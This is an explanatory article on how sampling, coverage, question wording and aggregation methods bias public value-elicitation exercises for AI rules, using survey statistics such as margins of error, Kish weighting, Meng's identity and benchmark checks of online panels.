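# Sampling and framing biases when AI values are collected from the public

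## How values are collected from the public, and where error enters

Value elicitation means asking people, by survey, vote, ranking or interview, what they think should guide a decision or an AI system. Companies that build chatbots use it to help write the rules their models follow. Every chatbot has defaults for which requests it refuses, which it hedges on, and what tone it takes on politics or sex. Developers write many of these defaults down in a document that they use in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec.

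Developers give several reasons for consulting the public. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI argues that no one person or body should decide how an AI behaves for everybody, and that defaults matter even where users can personalise a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, adds that what counts as harm depends on the person and the setting, and that the people a model harms are well placed to notice. It also draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, since there is no moral theory that everyone accepts. On this view, a fair procedure gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its outcome even when they dislike some of the principles. If a rule's legitimacy depends on how people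 arrived at it, then a skewed choice of participants or a slanted question weakens that legitimacy.

### Four formats

To compare the ways of asking, suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should give its own view on abortion. Real developers need a policy on this. Under Anthropic's constitution, as learntechmaury quotes it in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the company's model should "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions".

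In a fixed questionnaire, every participant gets the same questions in the same words and picks from answers that the researcher wrote in advance. The developer might ask participants to rate the sentence "A chatbot should give its own view on abortion" by ticking one of five boxes, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and then calculate the percentage who ticked each box. Anthropic has surveyed Americans about AI, asking among other things whether they trust AI companies to decide how AI develops. Closed answers are easy to count and to compare between groups. But none of the five boxes lets a participant say that the chatbot should give its view only alongside the opposing one.

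In a wiki-survey, participants write part of the questionnaire themselves. Huang and colleagues used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. Before participants add anything, the organisers enter seed statements to show the first voters what a usable statement looks like. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. Huang and colleagues place wiki-surveys between two schools of democratic theory: social choice theory, which combines preferences by formula, and deliberative theory, which relies on discussion and the weighing of arguments.

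Participants can rank model answers without ever seeing a rule. OpenAI showed people a prompt and four candidate replies, and asked them to rank the replies, explain their choices and score a set of written criteria. For the abortion question, the prompt might be "Do you think abortion is wrong?", and the replies might include a polite refusal, an even-handed summary and a frank opinion. Each participant judges a concrete case, and the researcher then has to infer a general rule from many such judgments, which OpenAI concedes is not an exact science.

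The fourth format is the chatbot interview, in which a language model asks an open question and bases its next question on the reply, much as a human interviewer would. Anthropic built a tool of this kind, Anthropic Interviewer, to conduct detailed interviews on a scale that would otherwise require running many hundreds by hand. The tool can interview people in their own language. It then sorts their answers into themes with illustrative quotations, which Anthropic's researchers check and interpret. In a 2023 trial, a chatbot used the same basic format to interview 500 Americans about their values.

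### Total survey error

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error, which they began to develop in the 1940s, to identify what can go wrong at each step from the population to the published figure. A random sample gives unbiased estimates under certain textbook conditions, but surveys in the field seldom meet them. According to *Total survey error* (Groves and Lyberg, 2010), the framework arose as a way to think about that gap. Researchers rarely measure every component of a survey's error, because doing so takes a lot of extra work. Groves and Lyberg see the framework's lasting value in survey design, when researchers can still trade costs against errors.

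One of the two main distinctions in *The total survey error framework*, part of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides errors by source into errors of representation and errors of measurement. Errors of representation arise when researchers generalize from the people who answered to the population, and errors of measurement arise when they infer what people think from their answers. A survey needs both good sampling and good questions, because perfecting one does not fix errors in the other.

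The other distinction is between bias and variance. Suppose the developer runs its abortion survey 1,000 times, each time with new participants. The results will differ from survey to survey, and variance measures how widely they scatter. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth. Adding participants to each survey reduces the scatter but generally doesn't reduce the bias. Salganik warns against caring only about bias. The developer will actually run just one survey, and in that survey a method with a small bias and little scatter can land closer to the truth than an unbiased method whose results scatter widely.

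### From the population to the rule

The developer must first specify whose opinions it wants, such as those of its own users, the adults of one country, or everyone a chatbot might affect, which is nearly everyone. Huang and colleagues argue that a project must name its public because it will otherwise tacitly treat one group's preferences as universal. Suppose the developer chooses adults in the United States.

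**Who is covered.** The developer has no list of all American adults to invite, so it turns to an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take paid online studies. Survey researchers call the list from which they select people a sampling frame. They call any mismatch between the frame and the target population coverage error. Salganik explains in *Representation*, part of *Bit by Bit*, that coverage error causes problems only when the people missing from the frame differ systematically from the people on it. Adults who rarely go online do not join online panels, and they may have quite different expectations of a chatbot from panel members. Entry conditions can narrow the frame further. Huang and colleagues screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without the filter had given them poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English, and acknowledges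 that this condition and others introduced selection bias.

Selection bias is a systematic difference between people who take part and people who do not. It can enter when people decide whether to join a panel, and again when panel members decide whether to accept a particular invitation. For example, an invitation that mentions abortion may well attract people with firm opinions about it.

Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and its population. Unlike selection bias, it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that 40% of American adults want a chatbot to give its view, but 50% of those willing to take the survey do. If 100 participants are drawn at random from the willing, the result will usually fall between 40% and 60%, and could by chance match the true figure. With 10,000 participants, it will usually fall between 49% and 51%, so the larger survey will look much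 more trustworthy but will almost certainly overstate support by about ten points.

The common remedy is a matched sample, chosen so that its shares of a few traits, such as age and sex, equal those of the population. Weighting makes a similar correction after the data are collected, by counting some respondents more than others. Both methods correct for traits the researcher has data on, and they improve the results to the extent that those traits correlate with people's answers. A sample can have the right number of women over 60 and still have too few churchgoers, which would matter for a question about abortion. Practical limits also restrict which traits can be used. Huang and colleagues matched their participants to the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not include race because they depended on the demographic tools of the survey company they had hired.

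Measurement error begins with how people read the question. "Should a chatbot give its own view on abortion?" could mean that the chatbot brings up its view unasked, or that it answers when a user wants to know. Two participants who both welcome an answer on request but dislike unprompted opinions can therefore reply "yes" and "no". The phrase "its own view" also implies that a chatbot has one, and a participant who doubts this may say "no" for a reason that has nothing to do with politics.

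A leading question has wording or context that makes one answer easier or more acceptable to give. "Should a chatbot push its opinion on abortion on users?" encourages a "no", while "Should a chatbot answer honestly when someone asks what it thinks about abortion?" encourages a "yes". A neutrally worded question can also be leading if it follows a page of questions about political manipulation. Salganik's *Bit by Bit* retells an old joke about two priests who consult their superiors. One asks whether he may smoke while praying and is told it is a sin, and the other asks whether he may pray while smoking and gets permission. Salganik argues that some wordings are plainly wrong, but that there is not always a single right one, because two wordings can ask about different attitudes. He recommends copying questions word for word from high-quality surveys, testing new ones on people from the sampling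 frame, and giving random halves of the sample different versions to measure how much the answers change.

The other formats have similar problems. Seed statements suggest to early voters what kinds of statements are worth proposing. In a ranking, participants can only order the replies they are shown, and OpenAI notes that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it received. An interviewing chatbot writes its questions during the interview, so different participants answer different questions, and any follow-up may be a leading question.

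**How the answer is recorded.** Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is known as acquiescence. If five in every hundred respondents do this, those five will agree that a chatbot should give its view on abortion and also agree that it should not. A survey that includes only one of these statements overstates support for it, and surveying more people does not remove the bias. Including both at least exposes the contradiction. The answer options also matter. A questionnaire without an "unsure" option makes people with no opinion appear to have one, and a strict ranking forces participants to order replies they may like equally well.

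Careless mistakes usually bias the result of a yes-or-no question, even though people make them in both directions. If 40% of people want to answer "yes" and one person in twenty ticks the wrong box, the "yes" side loses 2 points and gains 3 from the larger "no" side, so the result settles at 41% however many people take the survey. On a numerical scale, such mistakes can cancel out as more people respond.

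In open formats, someone must also turn free text into a usable record. Huang and colleagues rewrote some of their participants' statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." That edit seems unlikely to change the meaning, but a chatbot that condenses a ten-minute conversation about abortion into one sentence could change it much more.

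**How answers are merged.** The developer must then turn thousands of votes, rankings or transcripts into one rule. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and Huang and colleagues then scored each statement using what they call group-aware consensus. They estimated the probability that a random member of each group agrees with the statement, then multiplied these probabilities. A statement that a small group strongly rejects gets a low score even if most participants like it.

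Invented figures show how much depends on this choice. Let group A contain 80% of the participants and group B the other 20%.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot should never give a view on abortion | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| A chatbot should give a view on abortion only when asked | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

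On the same votes, a plain count ranks the ban first and group-aware consensus ranks the permission first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the methods reflect different ideas of what a public wants when it disagrees. Adding participants cannot settle which method to use.

Huang and colleagues then combined similar statements by hand, so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. They kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and they acknowledge that no true threshold existed. OpenAI had researchers and a reasoning model use the rankings to propose changes to the Model Spec. It then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and practical constraints, but did not take the final proposals back to the participants. Our imaginary developer might end up with a rule that no participant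 has voted on, such as "Do not volunteer a view on abortion; if a user asks for one, give it briefly and present the main opposing view."

### Estimating and discovering

Public input can be used to discover views worth considering, as well as to estimate how common a view is. The accuracy of an estimate that 40% of the public holds a view depends on how closely the participants match the population. A close match matters less for discovering views, because one participant is enough to raise a good idea, and the idea is just as good if the sample has twice as many graduates as it should.

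Sample size also matters differently when the aim is to collect ideas rather than estimate how common they are. If a fraction *p* of the people who might take part would raise a certain point, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants raises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a point that one person in a hundred would raise, the chance is about 63% with 100 participants and over 99% with 500. A modest exercise can therefore find most uncommon views among the people it draws on. It cannot find a view held only by people outside that pool, because *p* is then zero and increasing *n* makes no difference. Including too few members of a group is a serious fault in an estimate but often tolerable when collecting ideas, while leaving the group out entirely undermines both.

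The importance of measurement errors also depends on whether the aim is to estimate percentages or to find ideas. Acquiescence inflates percentages but rarely hides an idea. A leading question can do both, since a participant who senses which answer is welcome may not voice an awkward thought.

Closed-answer questionnaires are suited to estimating how common views are, but they uncover very little that is new because the researcher has already written every possible answer. Interviews are much better for discovering views. Polis attempts both by having participants propose statements that other participants then vote on. The statements should be judged by the standard for discovery, and the vote counts by the standard for estimation. If an interview yields the idea that a chatbot should discuss abortion differently with a frightened teenager than with a student writing an essay, the idea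 deserves attention whoever suggested it. But if the developer reports that 30% of the public shares the idea, that figure has to meet the standard for an estimate.

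## What statistical theory says about a sample of 500

### Margin of error

Suppose the developer draws 500 American adults at random, and 30% of them say that a chatbot should discuss abortion differently with a frightened teenager. The share among all adults is probably close to 30%, and the margin of error gives the conventional range:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the developer repeated the survey many times, the results would scatter around the true share with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), called the standard error, where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people who answered. Unless the sample is very small, the scatter roughly follows a bell curve, so about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 500, that margin is 4.0 points, so the developer would report a range of 26% to 34%. About 95 in every 100 ranges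 calculated this way contain the true share.

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly (*p* = 0.5), where it is 4.4 points for 500 people. Researchers don't know *p* before the survey, so they customarily plan with 0.5, as the course text *Survey Sample Size and Weighting* explains. Solving the same formula for *n* gives the number of people needed for a chosen margin. A margin of 1 point requires 9,604 people, about 19 times as many as 500, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

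The formula does not include the size of the population. Strictly, the margin should be multiplied by about √(1 − n/N), where *n* is the sample size and *N* is the population size. For 500 people out of 250 million adults, that factor differs from 1 by one part in a million. For 500 employees of a company with 5,000 staff, it is 0.95, and the margin falls from 4.4 points to 4.2. Langer Research, a polling firm, tells users of its margin-of-error calculator to enter a population size only when the sample is about 5% of the population or more. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) compares this to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred, and random selection is the equivalent of stirring.

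The margin of error is wider for smaller subgroups. If 50 of the 500 participants are under 25, the margin for their answers is 14 points. For a subgroup of 15 it is 25 points, though this is a rough guide because the bell curve fits such small samples poorly. One person in a group of 15 moves the result by nearly 7 points. Margins are also wider for individual comparisons in the 2023 trial. Each participant compared only a few pairs of values, so the relevant *n* for any one comparison is far below 500.

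Differences between groups are even less certain. The margin for a difference is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared margins. With 50 participants under 25 and 450 older ones, that margin is nearly 15 points, so a ten-point gap between young and old could easily be chance. To get a margin of 4.4 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the public, the developer would need to draw a random sample of 5,000 or recruit extra members of that group. Readers can miss these larger margins because, as Pew Research Center notes, polling organisations often state only the margin for the whole survey.

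### Rare views

If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the chance that at least one of *n* random participants holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 participants, this chance drops quickly once fewer than 1% of people hold the view. It is 92% for a view held by 0.5% of people and 39% for a view held by 0.1%. In a country of 250 million adults, 0.1% is 250,000 people.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds a view, the developer needs about 3/*p* random participants, where *p* is the share of the public that holds it. For a view held by 0.1% of the public, that is about 3,000 people. If none of 500 random participants holds a view, the developer can conclude only that the share is probably below 0.6%.

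These are the chances that someone with the view takes part, but the developer also needs that person to mention it. If half of the people who hold the 0.5% view never bring it up, the 92% chance falls to about 71%. It falls just as far if they are half as likely as other people to join the panel. Even when someone mentions the view, 500 people are too few to measure its support with any precision, since on average only two or three of them will hold it.

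### What unequal weights cost

Weighting an unbalanced sample adds to the chance error. Suppose that half of the public is over 45 but only 100 of the 500 participants are. To restore the balance, the developer gives each older participant a weight of 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.625. Those 100 people now determine half of the result, so any chance difference between their opinions and those of older people in general has a larger effect.

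The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for this loss. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted random answers that would give the same precision:

effective n = n / (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this example it is 0.75, so the effective sample size is 500/1.5625 = 320, and the margin of error grows from 4.4 points to 5.5. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. Kish's formula is an approximation for weights that are mostly unrelated to the answers. When the groups differ sharply in opinion, balancing them can remove some of the random variation in the estimate, making the true loss of precision smaller.

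A developer can limit the loss by capping the largest weights, but then the older participants still count for too little. Kish's formula covers only chance error, so a sample with an effective size of 320 can still be badly biased.

### A panel with too many AI users

A hypothetical panel of 500 matches the population on age, sex and party, but AI users make up 70% of the panel and only 40% of the population. The developer asks the panel about a proposed rule that 60% of users and 40% of non-users favour.

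- Support in the panel: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%
- Support in the population: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

The developer would probably announce, wrongly, that a majority favours the rule. The six-point error is the panel's 30-point excess of users multiplied by the 20-point difference in support between users and non-users. If either gap were zero, there would be no bias, so even a panel with far too many AI users gives an unbiased answer to any question on which users and non-users agree.

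Matching on age, sex and party does not help, because the panel has too many AI users within each of those groups. Recruiting more people in the same way does not help either, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure. The last column of this table gives the chance that the reported range contains the true 48%. For an unbiased survey, it would be 95% in every row.

| Participants | Expected result | Margin of error | Chance that the range contains 48% |
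|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 13.8 points | 86% |
| 500 | 54% | 4.4 points | 23% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 1.4 points | practically zero |

Meng likewise argues in general terms that a small sample's wide margin of error gives some protection against being misled by the sample's bias. The small survey's stated uncertainty is closer to its real uncertainty, though the survey is no more accurate than the others. Courtney Kennedy, then director of survey research at Pew, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). She said pollsters had nothing else to offer readers, although the margin covers only one kind of error.

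Weighting can correct this panel if the developer asks participants whether they use AI and knows that 40% of the population does. Each user then gets a weight of 0.57 and each non-user a weight of 2. The expected result becomes 48%, which removes a six-point bias. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size falls from 500 to 350 and the margin of error widens to 5.2 points, but removing the bias is worth that loss of precision.

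The correction also depends on the panel's non-users holding the same opinions as non-users elsewhere. People who take online studies but avoid chatbots may differ from other non-users. If 45% of them favour the rule, compared with 40% of non-users in the population, the weighted result is 51%. Half of the bias remains, and the developer still wrongly reports majority support.

### Meng's identity

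The AI-user calculation works because the example supplies every number. Real panels differ from the population in many ways at once, most of them unknown. Meng showed that, whatever the reasons, the error of a sample average is exactly the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer a person would give. It is positive if people who favour the rule are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if participation is unrelated to opinion. The second term depends on the fraction of the population missing from the data and is zero only when everyone has answered. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question σ is √(p(1 − p)), so it is largest when opinion splits evenly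 and zero when everyone agrees.

To derive the formula, we give each person in the population a 1 if they take part and a 0 if they do not. The sample average minus the population average then equals the covariance of this number with people's answers, divided by the fraction *f* = n/N who take part. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, here √(f(1 − f)) and σ, so dividing by *f* gives the correlation times √((1 − f)/f) times σ. This holds however people came to take part, but it requires that they report their opinions truthfully.

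To see how the terms combine, take 250,000 answers from a population of 250 million, an evenly divided public and a correlation of 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √999 × 0.5, or 7.9 points, while the textbook margin of error is 0.2 points. A simple random sample with typical errors of that size would contain only about 40 people. Meng's version of the effective sample size therefore includes bias, which Kish's does not:

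effective n ≈ (f/(1 − f)) / ρ²

Since ρ enters as a square, doubling the correlation divides the effective sample size by four.

At this rate of participation, even a correlation of 0.005 means a lopsided sample. About 11.6 in every 10,000 supporters of the rule take part, against 8.4 in every 10,000 opponents, so supporters make up 58% of the sample. Meng concedes a similar point about his own example, where a small absolute difference in response rates is large relative to the rates themselves.

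How large ρ can be also depends on the fraction of people who take part. In a sample of 500 from 250 million evenly divided people, ρ reaches its maximum of about 0.0014 only if every participant is a supporter. In the AI-user panel, a ρ of only 0.00017 produces the six-point error. When both bias and chance are counted, the panel's 500 answers estimate national support about as well as answers from 60 randomly chosen people.

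Meng uses the identity to derive what he calls the law of large populations. If ρ stays the same, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of the population size. The soup analogy still holds under random selection, because ρ is then only about 1/√N and the two effects cancel. Without random selection, nothing guarantees that they will. The law compares studies with the same ρ, but ρ can change when a survey grows. If the developer enlarges the AI-user panel tenfold using the same recruitment method, ρ rises by a factor of √10 and the error stays at six points.

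Intuition about large samples comes partly from the extreme case where the sample is nearly the whole population. A sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased, as Valerie Bradley and her co-authors acknowledge in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post replying to objections. But this advantage shrinks quickly as the sample covers less of the population. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, answers from half of the eligible voters in the United States, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than 400 random ones.

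Meng estimated ρ for a real survey by comparing votes in the 2016 presidential election with answers to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey that recruited mostly from opt-in panels. For stated intention to vote for Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005. He then imagined that all the polls before the election had together reached 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, with the same ρ. Their answers would have been about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400 people, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points instead of the 0.06 points that the raw count implies.

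### Vaccination surveys with a known answer

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the survey alone, because it has no data on people who didn't take part. They need to know the true answer from another source. For COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, that source was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collected counts of the doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) used those counts to check three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

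| Survey | Approximate size | Recruitment | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users, through the news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Households with a phone number or email address on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Standing panel recruited from random postal addresses | 4.2 points |

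The CDC figures were imperfect too, because some states reported late. If the official count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been 14 to 20 points, still far outside its margin of error. The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95% ranges contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size for the national vaccination rate was below 10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01.

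Some of the causes are visible in the data. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its weights did not correct for education or race. Less educated adults were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey did weight on education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Neither survey weighted on political affiliation or rural residence, which may have contributed to the errors.

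A further test suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as a stand-in for the Facebook survey's method. The overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey's overestimate at the time was 11 points. Ipsos had recruited its panel from random addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

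Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official rate. A later study, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared two surveys in India. A Facebook survey with a median of 25,000 answers was wrong by 37 points on average, and a designed survey of about 2,700 was wrong by 14.

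### When a biased survey is still useful

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the US Facebook survey, dispute the study's assessment of it in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to a draft of the study. They agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect local outbreaks and changes over time, and a bias that stays constant cancels out of such comparisons. They measured how well the survey ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate, using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly. The correlation was about 0.8 by early May 2021. Even in late March, when the states had similar rates and were hard to rank, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as well. Effective sample size therefore depends on the question, and the survey was equivalent to ten random answers for estimating the national rate but to thousands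 for ranking the states.

The published study supports them on this point, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for May, up from 0.31 in March. The evidence on change over time is less favourable, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The survey correctly showed vaccination rising but substantially overstated the rise. Without the CDC's counts, nobody could have known that its bias was changing.

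The same distinction applies to questions about values. The AI-user panel overstates national support for the proposed rule, but it may correctly show that young adults favour the rule more than older adults do if its surplus of AI users inflates support by about the same amount in both age groups. If only the older panel members are unusually keen on AI, the panel's results could hide the age gap or even reverse it.

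Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the identity cannot separate biased participation from false answers. Some respondents may have claimed a vaccination they never had. Bradley and colleagues accept that, in this case, ρ is a general index of data quality rather than a true correlation. A developer who sees only the total error would not know whether to recruit different people or rewrite the question.

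In a survey of values, the developer cannot measure even the total error, because no official count shows how many Americans want a chatbot to volunteer its opinions. Meng suggests borrowing plausible figures for ρ from similar surveys whose true answers later became known, and testing how far they would move the result. Those surveys must have a comparable rate of participation, since a ρ of 0.005 is realistic for a poll of millions but impossible for a panel of 500. For a small panel, borrowing the bias in percentage points is simpler. If comparable panels have missed known facts by about six points, a reported majority of 54% does not establish that most of the public agrees.

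## Checks of online panels against known facts

### Pew's benchmark comparison

Researchers can measure a panel's bias by asking about things official statistics already record, such as whether a person received food stamps last year. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023), a Pew Research Center study, compares six online samples of about 5,000 American adults each, all given the same questionnaire. Three were opt-in samples, and the other three came from panels that recruit by writing to home addresses drawn at random from a postal list. Mercer and Lau compared the answers with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health, work and family life.

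Mercer and Lau measured average absolute error, the typical distance between an estimate and the official figure. It was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random panels. The opt-in vendors had filled quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Mercer and Lau then weighted every sample on a longer list of traits, including party, religion and frequency of internet use. The 5.8-point error therefore remained after a more thorough correction than matching on age, sex and party.

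| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, random panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Black, not Hispanic | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| High school education or less | 6.8 points | 3.6 points |

The group figures cover 25 of the benchmarks. The opt-in error for all adults on those 25 was 6.4 points. Little of the gap is due to chance, because the samples were large.

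Opt-in samples did well in some cases. Their error for people aged 65 and over was only 2.6 points. Two of the three came within a point of the true turnout in the 2020 presidential election, which every random panel overstated by 8 or 9 points. People who accept a postal invitation to join a panel are unusually active citizens, and weighting on voter registration and volunteering did not fully correct for that.

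Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) compared nine opt-in samples from eight vendors and found that their accuracy varied substantially. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias figure from one panel applies to another.

### Bogus respondents

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from false answers. According to official data, 0.1% of American adults received at least three of the four benefits in the questionnaire (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation), but 6% to 9% of participants in the opt-in samples claimed to. About 8% of opt-in participants answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with about 1% on the random panels. The opt-in share was 15% among those who gave an age under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic.

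Pew uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. Mercer and Lau doubt that many of them are really young or Hispanic. Claiming to be either may help them qualify for a survey, and they may pick recent birth years because those were at the top of the questionnaire's drop-down list. Mercer and Lau say these explanations are speculative.

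In 2022 Pew asked opt-in participants whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said they did, compared with 2% of the others.

The same problem can distort poll results about opinions. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", and that 48% wanted abortion to be illegal always or except in special circumstances. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew put the same questions, word for word, to 5,140 members of its random panel, the figures for young adults were 3% and 23%. Pew's panel also has errors, but other random surveys had found opposition to abortion among young adults far below 48% too. A developer who asked young Americans about AI through a similar opt-in poll could be wrong by a similar amount.

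In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in sample of 11,114 adults surveyed just after the 2024 presidential election. The first uses trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second uses a commercial prescreening service that checks people's devices and their answers to a few short questions before the survey begins. The third keeps only people whose name and address appear in a national voter file.

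| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written open answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average gain for an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

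Matching to the voter file made the sample worse because honest people were more reluctant to give their names and addresses. Only 3% of those who refused had answered "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

All three methods also moved the estimated election result further from the actual one, a Trump win by about two points. According to Mercer, bogus respondents tend to claim they voted for the winner, and their false answers had hidden a surplus of Harris supporters among the honest participants. A developer who removes bogus respondents may therefore still have to correct the political balance of the rest. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that strict screening can also distort findings, because some of the people it removes add to a sample's diversity.

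### Tests of Prolific

The 500 participants in the 2023 trial came from Prolific, a platform where people are paid to take part in academic and commercial studies. Its "representative sample" option fills quotas so that participants' demographics resemble the population's. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels like Prolific's, and says that a margin of error for such a sample is misleading (quoted in Langer, 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*).

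*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares 1,510 Americans recruited through this option with 1,099 from a sample that the polling firm Ipsos and others supplied. Both groups answered the same survey about AI in November and December 2024. Prolific came close to the census on age and sex, and roughly matched it on race and region. The two samples differed on traits that Prolific's quotas left out:

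| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| None of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |

Prolific participants were also more liberal. After weighting to the census, the researchers still found statistically significant differences on 82% of the survey's items. Prolific participants saw less risk in AI and expressed less moral concern for it. Among Prolific participants, 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

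Prolific's surplus of AI users does not explain the gap in moral concern. People with more exposure to AI tended to express more moral concern for it, which should have made Prolific's average higher. All the demographic and AI-related traits in the researchers' model together explained 4% of that gap. On perceived threat, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed. No trait, including exposure to AI, reliably explained the differences between the samples. The published profiles of the two samples cover political leaning but not political interest, so they can't show whether people who follow politics closely differ in their views of AI.

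The Ipsos sample isn't a reliable benchmark either. It had quotas for age, sex, region, race, education and income, but it came from several online panels and so may include bogus respondents. In that sample 17% said that sentient AIs already exist, compared with 11% on Prolific, and a tendency to tick "yes" could account for some of the difference. Results from two samples meant to represent the country can differ by nine points on AI policy, and the comparison doesn't show which is closer to public opinion.

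### Answers written by language models

Some paid participants paste a chatbot's text into open questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in the summer of 2025 by recording what 250 participants copied, pasted and typed during a short survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, they flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) in the basic version of the survey. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, they flagged 84%.

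*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, reports a higher figure. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, 34% said they had used language models to help answer open questions. The two results are compatible, since a person who sometimes uses a chatbot may not have used one in Xu and Malkin's five-minute survey.

Asking participants whether they used AI is a poor check. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using it, although recordings suggested that five had. When the researchers asked a separate group of 50 not to use AI, they flagged nobody. This is promising for a measure that costs nothing, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but left many useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

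Text from language models makes open-ended answers more alike. Xu and Malkin compared suspected AI answers with the rest, scoring how similar in meaning the answers in each group were. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, the suspected AI answers averaged 0.54 and the rest 0.35. Each suspected AI answer typically covered four themes, compared with one for the rest. Even so, only 11% of the suspected AI answers asked for data to be deleted, compared with about 30% of the rest. A developer collecting ideas could therefore receive longer answers that less often mention what people want.

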